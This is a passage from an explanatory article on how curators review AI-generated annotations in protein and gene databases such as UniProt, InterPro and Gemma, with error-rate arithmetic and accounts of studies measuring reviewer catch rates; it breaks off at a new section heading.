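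The reason for a rejection also determines how a database can reuse the decision. If a curator rejects an annotation because experiments show that the protein lacks the function, the database can block that combination of protein and function in future or add a NOT annotation. If the curator rejects it because the paper doesn't contain the necessary experiment, the annotation may still be true. Another paper could later provide the evidence, and a block would then keep out a correct annotation. Database staff can't distinguish these cases if the curator records only "rejected".

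Sometimes an annotation is wrong because the vocabulary lacks the right category. Bouzinier and Etin's format had no category for a genetic risk score, which combines many variants, so the annotation had to list the score as a single variant. Bouzinier and Etin record such gaps and add a new category only when a second paper independently needs it. By the end of the study they had added two categories, and 15 other proposals were waiting. Without these records, a developer might have tried to train the model to choose better among categories that were all wrong.

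Developers can also use the decisions to improve a model. LitSuggest, a tool that recommends papers to curators at UniProt and several other databases, already learns from the papers they accept and reject. Wood and colleagues propose something similar for annotations. However, if reviewers often accept a certain kind of wrong annotation, the model would learn to repeat that mistake. Developers could reduce this risk by checking the entry for what the curator read and giving more weight to decisions by curators who had read the full paper.

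None of this is possible if a database doesn't record which annotations involved AI. CIViC has stricter reading requirements than GOFlowLLM, but it doesn't yet require contributors to declare AI use in their submissions. Its policy forbids them to conceal heavy use of AI and asks them to be open about it when relevant or when asked. Even so, if a tool later turned out to make a systematic mistake, CIViC's editors might have trouble finding the entries written with its help.

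## What can curators do when there are millions of labels?

In 2022 UniProt published names written by a Google model, ProtNLM, for about 49 million proteins it had previously listed as "Uncharacterized protein". UniProt's curators could not give each name the five to ten minutes that curators spent on each GOFlowLLM paper, so they judged samples and passed their findings to the developers. Automatic criteria decided which names to publish. By early 2024 the number of published ProtNLM names had fallen to about 29 million, partly because UniProt had tightened those criteria.

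### From a sequence to a name

In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of ProtNLM's main developers, explains that the model works like a translation program, taking a protein's amino acid sequence as a sentence in one language and returning a name as a sentence in another. An encoder turns the sequence into numbers, and a decoder uses these to write the name one piece of text at a time. Because the model composes names instead of choosing them from a fixed list of categories, it can name functions that no such list includes. It can also write an ordinary-sounding name for a protein unlike anything in its training data.

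The developers trained the model in stages. The 2025 edition of *UniProt* says that they started with about 30 million varied, unlabeled sequences, and then used sequences from Pfam, a database of protein families and domains, to teach the model to write each sequence's family identifier and a one-line description. A separately trained model then learned to name whole proteins. Levy Karin and Steinegger (2025), in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, report that its training set had about 232 million pairs of sequences and names, from 153.5 million UniProt entries.

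Swiss-Prot has fewer than 600,000 entries, so over 99% of those 153.5 million came from the unreviewed section. Before training, the team removed names it considered unsuitable and standardized others. This kind of cleaning can catch faults that written naming rules cover, such as a locus tag used as a name, but it can do little about a well-formed name on the wrong protein. For example, it would not have corrected the name of the algal malate dehydrogenase that UniProt once listed as a lactate dehydrogenase.

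Gane said that in hindsight the team would have chosen the training names more strictly, because it had since learned which names biologists prefer and where UniProt's existing names came from.

Later versions of ProtNLM combine the predictions of several models, some of which also receive the organism's name. The organism's name makes a model more likely to use a normally viral name, such as "capsid protein", for viral proteins and less likely to use it for others. Unlike a taxon constraint, however, this added input doesn't forbid the wrong use.

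### What the curators could and couldn't judge

The developers tested ProtNLM on proteins that had entered UniProt after the release they used for training. According to Levy Karin and Steinegger, who summarise the team's draft paper, the predicted name was identical to the recorded one in 57% of cases. Expert curators examined a sample of the rest, and from their judgements the team estimated that another 35% of all names were correct. The curators could neither support nor reject the remaining 8%.

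An exact match is too strict a test because a protein can have several correct names. For example, *Whole Proteome Clustering of 2,307 Proteobacterial Genomes Reveals Conserved Proteins* grouped the sequences of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold, and listed their names in databases. About 67% were named "GroEL", 14% "GroL" and 12% "60 kDa chaperonin". A model that called every one of them "60 kDa chaperonin" would be right each time but match only 12% of the records. Gane called this the biggest challenge of the project, since someone has to check whether each mismatch is a mistake.

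In another way, an exact match is too lenient, because it partly measures agreement with older programs, as in DeepECtransformer's test. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) also found that common tests of models that describe proteins in words suffer from data leakage, meaning the training data already contains the answers or something very close to them. ProtNLM's test may have had this problem too, since many of the "new" proteins probably had close relatives in the training set.

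The 92% that matched or that curators accepted is hard to apply to the 49 million, because the test proteins already had names to compare with. ProtNLM's published names went to proteins that UniProt's usual automatic systems had failed to annotate, according to *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run UniProt. Elena Speretta, the EMBL-EBI curator who worked most closely with Google, considered the names "remarkably good" overall but said very little was known about many of the proteins.

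Suppose, for example, that ProtNLM names a bacterial protein "transposase", an enzyme that moves pieces of DNA around a genome. The curator can accept the name if the protein has a known transposase domain, or reject it if a paper shows that the protein does something else. But if there is no paper, no recognisable domain and no relative with a known function, the curator has nothing to compare the name with. Gane also said that when so little is known, even a human finds it hard to tell whether the model has got anything right.

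If the undecidable share of the 49 million names was also 8%, curators would have been unable to judge about 3.9 million. The real share was probably higher, because UniProt had chosen these proteins for how little was known about them.

Predicted structures can settle some of these cases. The team took about 1,500 uncharacterised proteins that ProtNLM had named "Cas9", the DNA-cutting protein used in gene editing, predicted their three-dimensional shapes, and searched experimentally determined structures for similar ones. Even some low-scoring predictions resembled Cas9 more than anything else. Of the 100 highest-scoring predictions, 68 were structurally related to Cas9 and another 16 to similar Cas proteins, so the name was probably close but wrong for those 16.

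This is useful evidence because the model never saw the structures. But it works only for proteins whose relatives have known structures, and a similar shape doesn't prove a shared function, as the case of YciO and TsaC showed.

The 2023 edition of *UniProt* says that the Google team also used curators' feedback in later rounds of model building. A few hours of expert time have much more influence this way than when spent correcting names one by one, because a change to the model can affect every name it generates.

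### Scores, evidence and 20 million fewer names

ProtNLM gives each name a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the name is, given the sequence. When UniProt introduced the combined model in release 2022_05, it replaced an earlier name whenever the new prediction scored higher.

A correct name can get a modest score if the model divides its probability between two right answers, such as "GroEL" and "60 kDa chaperonin", so it helps to see the alternatives. Google provided an online notebook that shows a protein's ten most likely names, and Gane suggested that agreement among them is a stronger signal. A second notebook looks for supporting evidence by searching for the predicted name on the UniProt pages of the protein and related proteins.

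An independent test of the first release showed why evidence from related proteins matters. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* describes a network that links proteins with similar sequences. The researchers selected "fully dark" groups, in which almost nothing had a functional annotation. They reasoned that if the model's names were no better than guesses, proteins in the same group would have many different names.

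In one group of 53 proteins, ProtNLM's names included "integrase", "dynein light chain", "prophage protein" and a subunit of a respiratory enzyme. The proteins all had the same fold, so most of these names had to be wrong. Other evidence favoured "prophage protein", a name that indicates the gene came from a virus but reveals little about the protein's function. In another group, the names included "transposase" and "acyl-CoA dehydrogenase", but the predicted structures suggested the proteins were enzymes that cut DNA. A curator who saw only one of these names would have had little reason to question it.

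*Uncovering new families and folds* reports that UniProt then changed its criteria from release 2023_01, combining several models, requiring a higher score, and automatically searching for corroborating evidence. Many of the invented names reverted to "Uncharacterized protein". The paper doesn't give the new threshold, so readers can't tell from it how much stricter UniProt became.

*UniProt Knowledgebase to Enable AI/ML Readiness and Applications* (Wu, 2024) gives the count for release 2024_01 as 28,972,944, about 20 million fewer than in 2022. The new criteria probably don't account for the whole difference, because UniProt also deletes redundant entries and other systems sometimes supply a better name. The criteria must also have removed some correct names, as any threshold that rejects millions of wrong ones would.

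The total was still above 28 million in release 2024_04, before UniProt's large cut. If ProtNLM's names had disappeared at the 43% rate that Raposo and colleagues report for the whole database, about 16 or 17 million would be left. This is a rough guess, because the proteomes UniProt kept may contain a different share of poorly understood proteins than those it removed.

All these names are in UniProt's unreviewed section, and users can trace each one to the algorithm that produced it. UniProt also offers a search that lists every ProtNLM prediction. The record of a name's source is easier to lose once the name is copied out of UniProt. By October 2022, a maize genome database was distributing ProtNLM's names in a table (Andorf, 2022). The table lists the old UniProt descriptions and the new ones in separate columns, with ProtNLM in the heading of the second. Anyone who copies only the name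 into another file loses the record that ProtNLM produced it.

### Reading every name, or reading a sample

If a curator needed one minute to check each name, the 49 million names would take about 817,000 hours, or 480 person-years at 1,700 working hours a year. The 100 to 200 full-time curators worldwide would need two and a half to five years to check them all, even if they did nothing else.

One minute per name is also optimistic, because it may be enough to notice that a name is impossible but not to read a paper or compare a protein with its relatives. At five minutes each, the job would take 2,400 person-years. Even at one minute each, the 29 million names left in 2024 would take 284 person-years.

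The obvious alternative is to check a random sample. If a share *p* of the names is wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no wrong names is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%. A curator who checks 300 names and finds nothing wrong can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. For 49 million names, that still allows 490,000 errors. A larger sample brings the limit down in proportion:

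| Names checked, all correct | Time at one minute each | Highest error rate still plausible | Possible errors among 49 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 1% | 490,000 |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 0.1% | 49,000 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 0.01% | 4,900 |

Five hours' work is well worth it to find out whether a batch is fit to release. However, the curator still doesn't know which names outside the sample are wrong, and so can correct only the errors in the sample.

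The calculation also assumes that curators recognise every wrong name. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or 980,000 wrong names. Undecidable names are a bigger problem. With 24 undecidable names in a sample of 300 (8%), the error rate could be close to zero if all 24 are right, or at least 8% if all are wrong. A larger sample would contain the same proportion of undecidable names, so only new evidence about those proteins would resolve the doubt.

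A simple random sample is also bad at finding errors that are concentrated in one family. Suppose ProtNLM gave the same wrong name to all 1,000 members of a family. The chance that a sample of 300 would include any of them is about 0.6%. Curators can instead take a few names from each of many families, or sample more heavily from names with low scores. They then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, but they are more likely to find mistakes that affect whole families.

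### Checking a family or a rule

Curators can cover much more if one decision applies to many proteins. The 2023 edition of *UniProt* reports that 8,280 UniRules and 27,338 ARBA rules had annotated about 121 million unreviewed records, an average of 3,400 per rule. Spending an hour on every rule would take 21 person-years, while reading all 121 million records at one minute each would take almost 1,200.

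Curators can also examine a rule directly. In HAMAP, for example, software compares a protein with a profile of each family and applies a family's annotation rule if the protein matches its profile. The rule can contain conditions, so a curator who finds a group of exceptions can exclude that group and keep the annotation for the other proteins. UniProt also publishes ARBA's rules in human-readable form.

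ProtNLM has no such rules. The computation that produces a name is spread across the network's weights, so nobody can isolate the part responsible for "transposase" and correct it. Curators have to group the names themselves and look for problems in each group.

*Uncovering new families and folds* did this for the dark groups. It selected the 290 groups that had more than 50 proteins and in which over 20% of the words in the names were different. These groups contained 37,211 distinct sequences. It then began to define a Pfam family for each group, so that its members would get a consistent name. The 53 proteins with the contradictory names became "DUF6874" (DUF stands for "domain of unknown function"), which is true but much less informative to a biologist than "integrase".

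Working in groups saves more time when the groups are larger. At an hour per group, the 290 groups would take 290 hours, while reading the 37,211 names at one minute each would take 620 hours, so grouping is only about twice as fast. At these rates, groups of 60 or fewer proteins would save no time, and proteins with no close relatives can't be grouped.

Checking by family misses several kinds of error, including a wrong name that the model uses consistently. *Uncovering new families and folds* counted dark groups as suspicious only if their names varied, and most had fairly uniform names. But a model tends to treat similar sequences alike whether it is right or wrong, so uniform names in a dark group are weak evidence that the names are correct.

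Another problem is that members of a family can differ, as with the sugar kinase YegV. A curator could correctly approve "sugar kinase" for the whole family, but approving a particular sugar would be wrong for some members. *Whole Proteome Clustering* cites an earlier estimate that between 5% and over 80% of annotations were wrong, depending on the enzyme superfamily, and that over-prediction was the largest cause.

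The boundary of a family can also be too broad. NCBI's *Protein Family Models* warns that Pfam's models usually have permissive cutoffs, because they are meant to find all of a protein's relatives, including those with other functions. NCBI deals with this partly by ranking the models it uses to name proteins. A model that supplies only a vague name gets a low rank, and one from an outside contributor can move up after further tests. The ranking lets a more specific and better-tested model override a general one, but someone still has to decide which models to rank highly.

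### Batches small enough to read

Some AI systems write one text for a whole protein family, which can leave few enough texts for curators to read them all. InterPro used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe about 5,500 families that had no description. At five to ten minutes each, one curator could check every description in about three to six months.

InterPro's *AI-generated descriptions* explains how a program collects the names and functional comments of a protein family's members in Swiss-Prot, adds the family's GO terms, and prompts GPT-4 to summarize them. A reviewer can check the summary against the same material, which is much easier than judging a name that a model predicted from sequence alone.

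The example in InterPro's documentation also shows what could go wrong. The family has three Swiss-Prot members, from fission yeast, mouse and human. The yeast protein is part of the machinery that removes unneeded sections from RNA. The mouse and human proteins regulate which sections it removes, and the human entry also links the protein to a damaged version of another gene's product in heart failure. If the summary presented the heart failure link as a property of the family, it would be wrong for yeast, even though every word would have a source in Swiss-Prot. The mouse and human comments are nearly identical, so a reader shouldn't count them as two independent findings.

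InterPro judged that GPT-4 generally writes reasonably good summaries when Swiss-Prot supplies enough information. But InterPro doesn't give an error rate in its documentation, or say whether a curator has read each description or how a reader could tell. Labeling each description "reviewed" or "unreviewed" would let readers distinguish text that a curator has compared with its sources from text that nobody has checked.

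LitSumm uses AI to summarise papers about RNAs that don't code for proteins, and checks the drafts automatically. This can spare reviewers from reading drafts with obvious faults, such as missing references. But if failed drafts go back to the model for revision, the share that pass will normally rise, even if the revisions satisfy the check without making the summaries more accurate. A higher pass rate is evidence of greater accuracy only if people have compared the passing summaries with the papers.

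### Letting a model screen first

A database could also use a second model to check the first model's labels and send curators only the ones it flags. Suppose 8% of the 49 million names are wrong, and the second model flags 90% of the wrong names and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about 5.8 million names, of which 2.3 million would be correct. At one minute per name, curators would need 57 person-years to read the flagged names, compared with 480 to read them all. The second model would miss about 390,000 wrong names.

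Wu describes a UniProt pilot in which a text-mining program called eMIND finds statements in abstracts about how mutations affect Alzheimer's disease. A language model then looks for the same information in each abstract, and the overlap between the two results contributes to a confidence score. Wu also describes plans to compare ProtNLM's predictions with a protein's other annotations and with similar sequences.

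The most detailed human check of such a system was of GeneAgent, which the US National Institutes of Health developed to describe what a group of genes has in common. According to AZBio's *NIH researchers develop AI agent that improves accuracy of gene set analysis*, GeneAgent first lists claims about the genes, then compares each claim with expert-curated databases and reports whether they support, partly support or refute it. Its developers added this comparison because a language model that checks its answer against its own knowledge can become more confident in a false claim.

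Two experts reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten groups of genes, chosen at random from a test collection of 1,106 groups. They judged 92% of the verdicts correct, leaving about ten or eleven that were wrong or only partly right. Verdicts on the same group may tend to be right or wrong together, so the 92% figure is less precise than it would be with 132 independent verdicts.

A high score of this kind doesn't necessarily mean a high catch rate. Suppose 121 of the 132 claims were true and 11 were false. A checker that called every claim "supported" would be right 92% of the time while catching no errors. GeneAgent does refute some claims, so it is presumably much better than that. But we can't calculate its catch rate without knowing how many of the 132 claims were false and how many of those it refuted, and AZBio's article doesn't include those numbers.

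Checking against outside databases reduces the risk of circular reasoning but may not eliminate it. If GeneAgent looked up WHR1 in a database that still described the protein as a kinase, it would find support for the outdated claim. ProtNLM's evidence search has a similar weakness. A predicted name may appear on a related protein's page because ProtNLM, or an older program whose names it was trained on, put it there. The search is more reliable if it counts only annotations based on experiments.

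Two different models can also share errors, because most protein models learn from UniProt and most language models read the same papers. In the eMIND pilot, both systems read the same abstract. If the abstract overstates what the experiment showed, both may give the same wrong answer.

Even a few shared errors can make a screen much less effective. Suppose a model writes 1,000 names, 80 of them wrong, and a second model catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share with the first. If the models share no errors, the second catches 72 and misses eight. If they share half, it catches 36 of the 40 unshared errors and none of the shared ones, so 44 wrong names pass. The screen would look equally good in both cases to someone who examined only the names it flagged.

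For this reason, the second model should use different evidence where possible, as in the Cas9 test, which compared structures. Curators should also read a random sample of the names that pass. In the example above, ignoring false alarms, a sample of 300 would contain about three wrong names if the models shared no errors and about 14 if they shared half. At one minute per name, a curator could tell these cases apart in about five hours, provided that the sample contained enough evidence to judge the names.

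## How many errors does expert review catch?

Expert review catches some errors, but the share is hard to estimate because most studies use curators' judgments to measure the AI's accuracy. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to give curators labels that other evidence had shown to be wrong and count how many they rejected. None of the studies below did this, so they give only indirect evidence about the catch rate.

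### What remains after review

The share of errors among the labels that curators accept depends on the AI's error rate *e*, the curators' catch rate *c*, and the share *f* of correct labels that curators reject by mistake. It is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the wrong labels that get past the curators, and the denominator is everything the curators accept.

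In the GOFlowLLM study, reviewers judged the GO term wrong in 13.3% of papers. Suppose that this is the true error rate and that curators reject 5% of correct labels. Of 1,000 labels, 133 are wrong and 867 are right. If the curators catch 80% of the errors, they accept about 27 wrong labels and 824 correct ones, so about 3.1% of the accepted labels are wrong. If they catch only 50%, the figure is 7.5%. The rates at which curators catch errors and reject correct labels are assumptions, because Green and colleagues measured neither.

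Mistaken rejections hardly change the result here. If curators never rejected a correct label, the 3.1% would fall only to 3.0%, though the database would keep the 43 correct annotations it now loses. But *f* matters when it is as high as *c*. A curator who rejects 5% of all labels at random catches only 5% of the errors, so the accepted labels are as error-prone as the AI's original output.

Even the 13.3% error rate is uncertain, because it counts only the terms that reviewers rejected, eight of 60. Suppose all eight rejections were right. If the reviewers noticed every error, the other 52 terms were all correct. If they noticed only half of the errors, another eight terms were wrong, which makes the AI's true error rate 27% and means that 15% of the accepted terms were wrong. The study would have reported 13.3% in either case.

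Zhang, Moylan and colleagues (2026) introduced FlyAOC, a benchmark that scores AI agents on how well they curate fruit fly genes. A benchmark like this can supply a value for *e* but not for *c*, because no curator reviews the agents' answers.

### Reviewed and unreviewed databases

If expert review works, reviewed databases should contain fewer errors than unreviewed ones. Using mostly records from 2005, Schnoes and colleagues compared four databases: Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, which are the two sections of UniProt; NR, a large collection from GenBank; and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. They chose 37 enzyme families that biochemists had studied in detail and examined 7,255 sequences that the databases had assigned to them.

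A sequence counted as misannotated if it failed any of four tests. It had to match the known patterns of its superfamily (a broad group of related enzymes) and of its specific family, contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score above a threshold set for that family. These tests seem to have been reliable. When other researchers published experiments on 27 more sequences, the tests classified 26 of them correctly.

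Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to 0% for most families, while average error rates in the other databases ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. The gap nearly disappeared for the terpene cyclases, where Swiss-Prot had 4% errors, KEGG 3%, NR 5% and TrEMBL 8%.

A few families had high error rates even in Swiss-Prot. One of its errors was to list the soybean protein P46417 as a lactoylglutathione lyase. Published experiments had shown that the protein was a glutathione transferase, and that a different soybean protein was the real lyase.

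TrEMBL and Swiss-Prot contain different proteins, so comparing them does not show the effect of review alone. Treating them as "before review" and "after review" would suggest that curators catch nearly everything. Schnoes and colleagues point out that Swiss-Prot over-represents the proteins that biologists know most about, and a program is also more likely to label those correctly.

The choice of which proteins to review could produce a large gap in error rates between the reviewed and unreviewed sections, even if review corrected nothing. Suppose programs mislabel 2% of well-studied proteins and 30% of obscure ones. If curators moved only the well-studied proteins into the reviewed section and never changed a label, the error rate would be 2% in that section and 30% in the other.

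Swiss-Prot's curators also write annotations themselves, so the comparison is partly between two ways of producing annotations. Rembeza and Engqvist add that all 37 families were well studied, unlike the enzyme class they tested in the laboratory. Curators have less evidence about less-studied classes, so they probably catch a smaller share of the errors there.

A fairer test would compare the same proteins' labels before and after review. Schnoes and colleagues didn't do this, so their results show that Swiss-Prot was more accurate, but not how much of the difference came from review.

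### Rechecking what curators recorded

Human curators also make mistakes, and AI annotation with review should have an error rate no higher than theirs. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (2014), Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues measured the human rate for EcoCyc, which covers *E. coli*, and the *Candida* Genome Database (CGD), which covers a group of yeasts.

The people who did the checking, called validators, worked for other institutions. A web service gave each validator a random gene. The validator chose up to five facts from its page, opened the paper cited for each, and looked for the fact. After a second look at the results, the researchers counted 10 errors in 633 facts:

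| | EcoCyc | CGD |
|---|---|---|
| Facts checked | 358 | 275 |
| Errors that validators reported | 8 | 13 |
| Errors that a second look confirmed | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmed error rate | 1.40% | 1.82% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 2.79% | 0.36 to 3.64% |

The overall rate was 1.58%. Keseler and colleagues also cite a 2009 recheck of 574 curated protein interactions, which found errors in 3.8%.

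Some of the ten errors came from hasty reading. One paper described an enzyme's activity in two parts of the cell, and a different section identified the protein in only one of them. The curator didn't connect the two sections and recorded the wrong location. Another curator missed a figure and relied on a confusing sentence in the text.

Of the 21 errors the validators reported, only ten were confirmed. In four of the other 11, the fact was true but the citation was wrong or incomplete, which is a real but less serious fault. If we count all 11 as false alarms, the validators wrongly rejected about 1.8% of the correct facts. That suggests the 5% in the earlier calculation may be a little high, although these validators were checking human work.

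Nobody rechecked the 612 facts that the validators passed, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. Keseler and colleagues say that someone unfamiliar with GO might not recognise a wrong GO term. If the validators noticed only half of the errors, the databases' true error rate would be about 3.2%.

The study also didn't count facts that curators had left out, or facts that later research had overturned.

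### Mouse strains and cell lines in Gemma

*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with human curators on a much larger set of records from Gemma, a database of curated public experiments on gene activity. Trained undergraduate assistants write Gemma's annotations, and a second curator reviews some of them.

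The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each experiment's public record and, where available, the paper's title, abstract and methods section. They asked the model to identify the mouse strains or cell lines used, choose the matching vocabulary terms, and quote the text that supported its choice. When its answer differed from Gemma's, a curator investigated which was right.

| | Mouse strains | Cell lines |
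|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 6,013 | 3,377 |
| Terms in the vocabulary | 156 | 46,032 |
| Experiments GPT-4o annotated correctly | 4,636 (77%) | 1,990 (59%) |
| Experiments where Gemma's curators were wrong | 230 | 17 |

On random samples of 500 experiments, Rogic and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance on these tasks between GPT-4o and either of two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

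In most of their strain errors, curators confused closely related strains, often because the sources were inconsistent. For example, one public record gave the strain as FVB, but the paper's methods section specified FVB/N, which the curator missed. At least 37% of the 247 curator errors involved an inconsistency like this. GPT-4o was useful here because it could quickly compare everything in the record and the paper.

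Using the model to find errors in curated records still takes human time. The model disagreed with Gemma's records on 1,799 strain experiments, and curators had to examine about eight disagreements for each error they found in their own records.

The 247 errors are also a minimum, because curators didn't examine experiments where GPT-4o and Gemma agreed and would have missed any mistake that appeared in both. There were probably some shared mistakes, since Rogic and colleagues found that the model's errors often resembled those of human curators. Curators also seem to have left some disagreements about cell lines unexamined. The study lists only 1,063 cell line experiments as manually reviewed, although GPT-4o's answer was wrong in 1,387 when judged against Gemma.

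A later check suggests the count for cell lines is much too low. A curator looked at 156 new cell line predictions from the additional models and judged 71 correct. The sample wasn't representative, but it shows that a prediction missing from Gemma is not necessarily wrong.

The study provides less evidence about how well curators would catch GPT-4o's errors. A reviewer could sometimes spot a mistake by comparing the answer with its supporting quotation. For example, GPT-4o once answered "FVB/NJ" while quoting text that mentioned only "FVB". But in 484 of the 1,377 experiments where GPT-4o got the strain wrong, its only error was leaving something out, so the answer contained no wrong strain for a reviewer to reject.

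We can use the formula to estimate the catch rate curators would need to bring the remaining errors down to the 1.58% that Keseler and colleagues found in human curation. The last column of this table gives the results, again assuming that curators reject 5% of correct labels.

| Task | AI's error rate | Left if curators catch 50% | Left if curators catch 80% | Catch rate needed to reach 1.58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
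| MicroRNA terms | 13.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Mouse strains | 23% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 95% |
| Cell lines | 41% | 26.8% | 12.8% | 98% |

The comparison is rough, because an "error" in the Gemma study could be a missing term, which Keseler and colleagues didn't count. Still, it shows how much larger a share of errors a database's curators must catch when the AI is less accurate. With cell lines, they could miss only one error in 50.

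### When curators disagree

In the Gemma study, one curator settled each disagreement between GPT-4o and the existing record. Another curator might have settled some differently, but Rogic and colleagues didn't measure how often.

*An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* describes a small test of agreement between GO curators. Three curators each chose ten papers they had already annotated and passed them to a colleague, who annotated them without seeing the first set of terms. The two curators chose the same GO term 39% of the time. In another 19% of cases, one term was a broader or narrower version of the other. In the remaining 43%, the terms came from different branches of the vocabulary. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

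A paper can support several GO terms, and two curators may each pick a different one, so these differences don't mean that 43% of the annotations were wrong. They do make a catch rate harder to measure, because a study that treats one curator's choices as the truth may count another curator's correct decision as a missed error or a mistaken rejection.

Researchers often measure the quality of curation by how much curators agree. According to *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort*, the standard approach is to calculate a score such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The same paper says that curators differ in experience, stamina and tendency to err, so a single catch rate for "expert review" would hide a lot of variation. Agreement can also mislead, because two curators who rely on the same outdated paper will choose the same wrong label.

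When a vocabulary's definitions are ambiguous, there is no clear way to count errors until someone rewrites them. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes an audit of PubChem's records of laboratory tests on chemicals. The language models and the one senior curator who checked them disagreed over "simple measurement" and "visual observation", because the definitions of both terms could be read in more than one way.

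### AI agents within the curators' range

The most detailed comparison of how much humans disagree with each other and how much they disagree with AI comes from descriptions of anatomy. Evolutionary biologists record features such as "sclerotic ossicles: greatly enlarged" (sclerotic ossicles are small bones in the eye). A curator translates this into two standard terms, "scleral ossicle" for the body part and "increased size" for its quality. Many descriptions are harder and require the curator to build an expression from several terms.

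Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, asked three trained curators to annotate 463 phenotype descriptions from seven studies of vertebrates. The curators first worked from the descriptions alone, then repeated the task with access to the papers and other sources. They then discussed their answers and agreed on a consensus version.

Each curator changed the annotations for more than half of the descriptions in the second round. Two of the three moved closer to the eventual consensus on at least some measures, but the curators did not become significantly more consistent with each other. This shift toward the consensus is some evidence that reading the paper helps a curator, though the consensus was developed from the second-round answers and so may have favoured that round.

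Six authors from the original studies also ranked five versions of the annotations for 55 features, without knowing who had made each version. With 1 as the best rank, the consensus averaged 2.55, the three curators averaged 2.62, 3.02 and 3.15, and an older text-mining program averaged 3.67. The consensus ranked best on average, but only slightly ahead of the best curator, and the authors put it first for only 21 of the 55 features.

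*Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) repeated the test with five AI agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents received the same papers and annotation guide as the curators, along with the vocabularies and a program that checked their output for invalid terms. Balhoff and Lapp compared the results on 344 descriptions, excluding those they had used to improve the agents' instructions.

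They scored each annotation by its similarity to the consensus. One of their four measures divides the number of broader terms that two annotations share by the number of distinct broader terms across the two. If each annotation has ten broader terms and they share eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

All five agents fell within the curators' range on nearly every measure. An agent was within range if its 95% confidence interval lay within one standard deviation of the curators' average. The three strongest agents, all from Anthropic, scored higher than two of the curators on three measures and matched or exceeded them on the fourth. The third curator, who had the most training, was still the best overall.

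The test may have favoured either side. The consensus had been public since 2018, so it could have been in the models' training data. The agents also used vocabularies that already contained the terms curators had added during the original study. But the same three curators had written the consensus, which probably made their own answers look better.

These scores can't be used as an error rate in the formula because they include partial credit. An agent that names the wrong bone still gets some credit for choosing a bone. The scores do suggest that the choice of reviewer matters. If either of the two lower-scoring curators had replaced the strongest agents' annotations with their own, the annotations would have been further from the consensus on average. Those curators might be better at reviewing annotations than writing them, since recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one,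 but the study didn't test this.

### Flaws that only confident reviewers noticed

Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, came closer to testing reviewers themselves. GO curators and others scored definitions of new vocabulary terms from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a person or one of three language models had written each one.

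The human definitions scored higher, averaging 4.33 for biological accuracy, compared with 4.06 for the best model. For overall usefulness, the averages were 4.07 and 3.63.

The reviewers could also rate their confidence in each judgement. When their confidence was lowest, they scored the AI and human definitions about equally. The gap widened as confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. However, there were only five levels of confidence, and the researchers appear to have calculated the correlation from the average gap at each level. If so, it is weak evidence of how consistently individual reviewers followed the pattern.

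Toro and colleagues attribute the pattern to experience, as do Wood and colleagues. But the study measured reviewers' self-reported confidence, which may also come from the obviousness of a particular flaw rather than experience.

A reviewer who can't tell a flawed definition from a good one will reject both at about the same rate, so *c* is close to *f* and review barely changes the share of accepted definitions that are flawed. A database could ask reviewers to record their confidence and send low-confidence cases to someone who knows the subject better. It would first need to check that this works for annotations and for models newer than the 2023 models in the study.

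### How researchers could measure the catch rate

One way to measure how many errors curators catch is to mix labels known to be wrong into their normal work. The *E. coli* predictions from DeepECtransformer would make a good starting set, because de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found published evidence against 119 of them and judged 166 correct. Curators who hadn't seen the study could review a mix of both groups, and researchers could count the missed errors and the mistaken rejections. If the curators caught 80% of the 119 errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 72% to 86%.

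The GOFlowLLM sample would be much too small to measure the share of errors that curators catch, even if someone established the truth about all 60 papers. If it contained eight errors and a curator caught six, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%.

Researchers can also invent errors, which takes less work, but the errors have to resemble real ones. If they assign milk production to a bacterium, curators will catch nearly all of them, and researchers will learn little about how well curators handle cases like YciO.

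Another way to estimate how many errors curators miss doesn't require knowing the errors in advance. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?* describes quality control in which two people curate each result independently and someone reviews the disagreements. If two curators instead reviewed the same AI labels, the overlap between their rejections would give an estimate of how many errors each had missed.

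Suppose the first curator finds 40 wrong labels, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first curator found 30 of the second's 50, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The second found 30 of the first's 40, or 75%. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67. Together the curators found 60, so both missed about seven.

This calculation assumes that the curators' mistakes are independent, which is often untrue. If there were another 40 errors too subtle for either curator to notice, the two lists would be the same, but the real catch rates would be about 37% and 47%. Someone would also have to confirm the rejections before counting them, since fewer than half of the errors reported by Keseler and colleagues' validators turned out to be real.

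## When do reviewers accept wrong suggestions?

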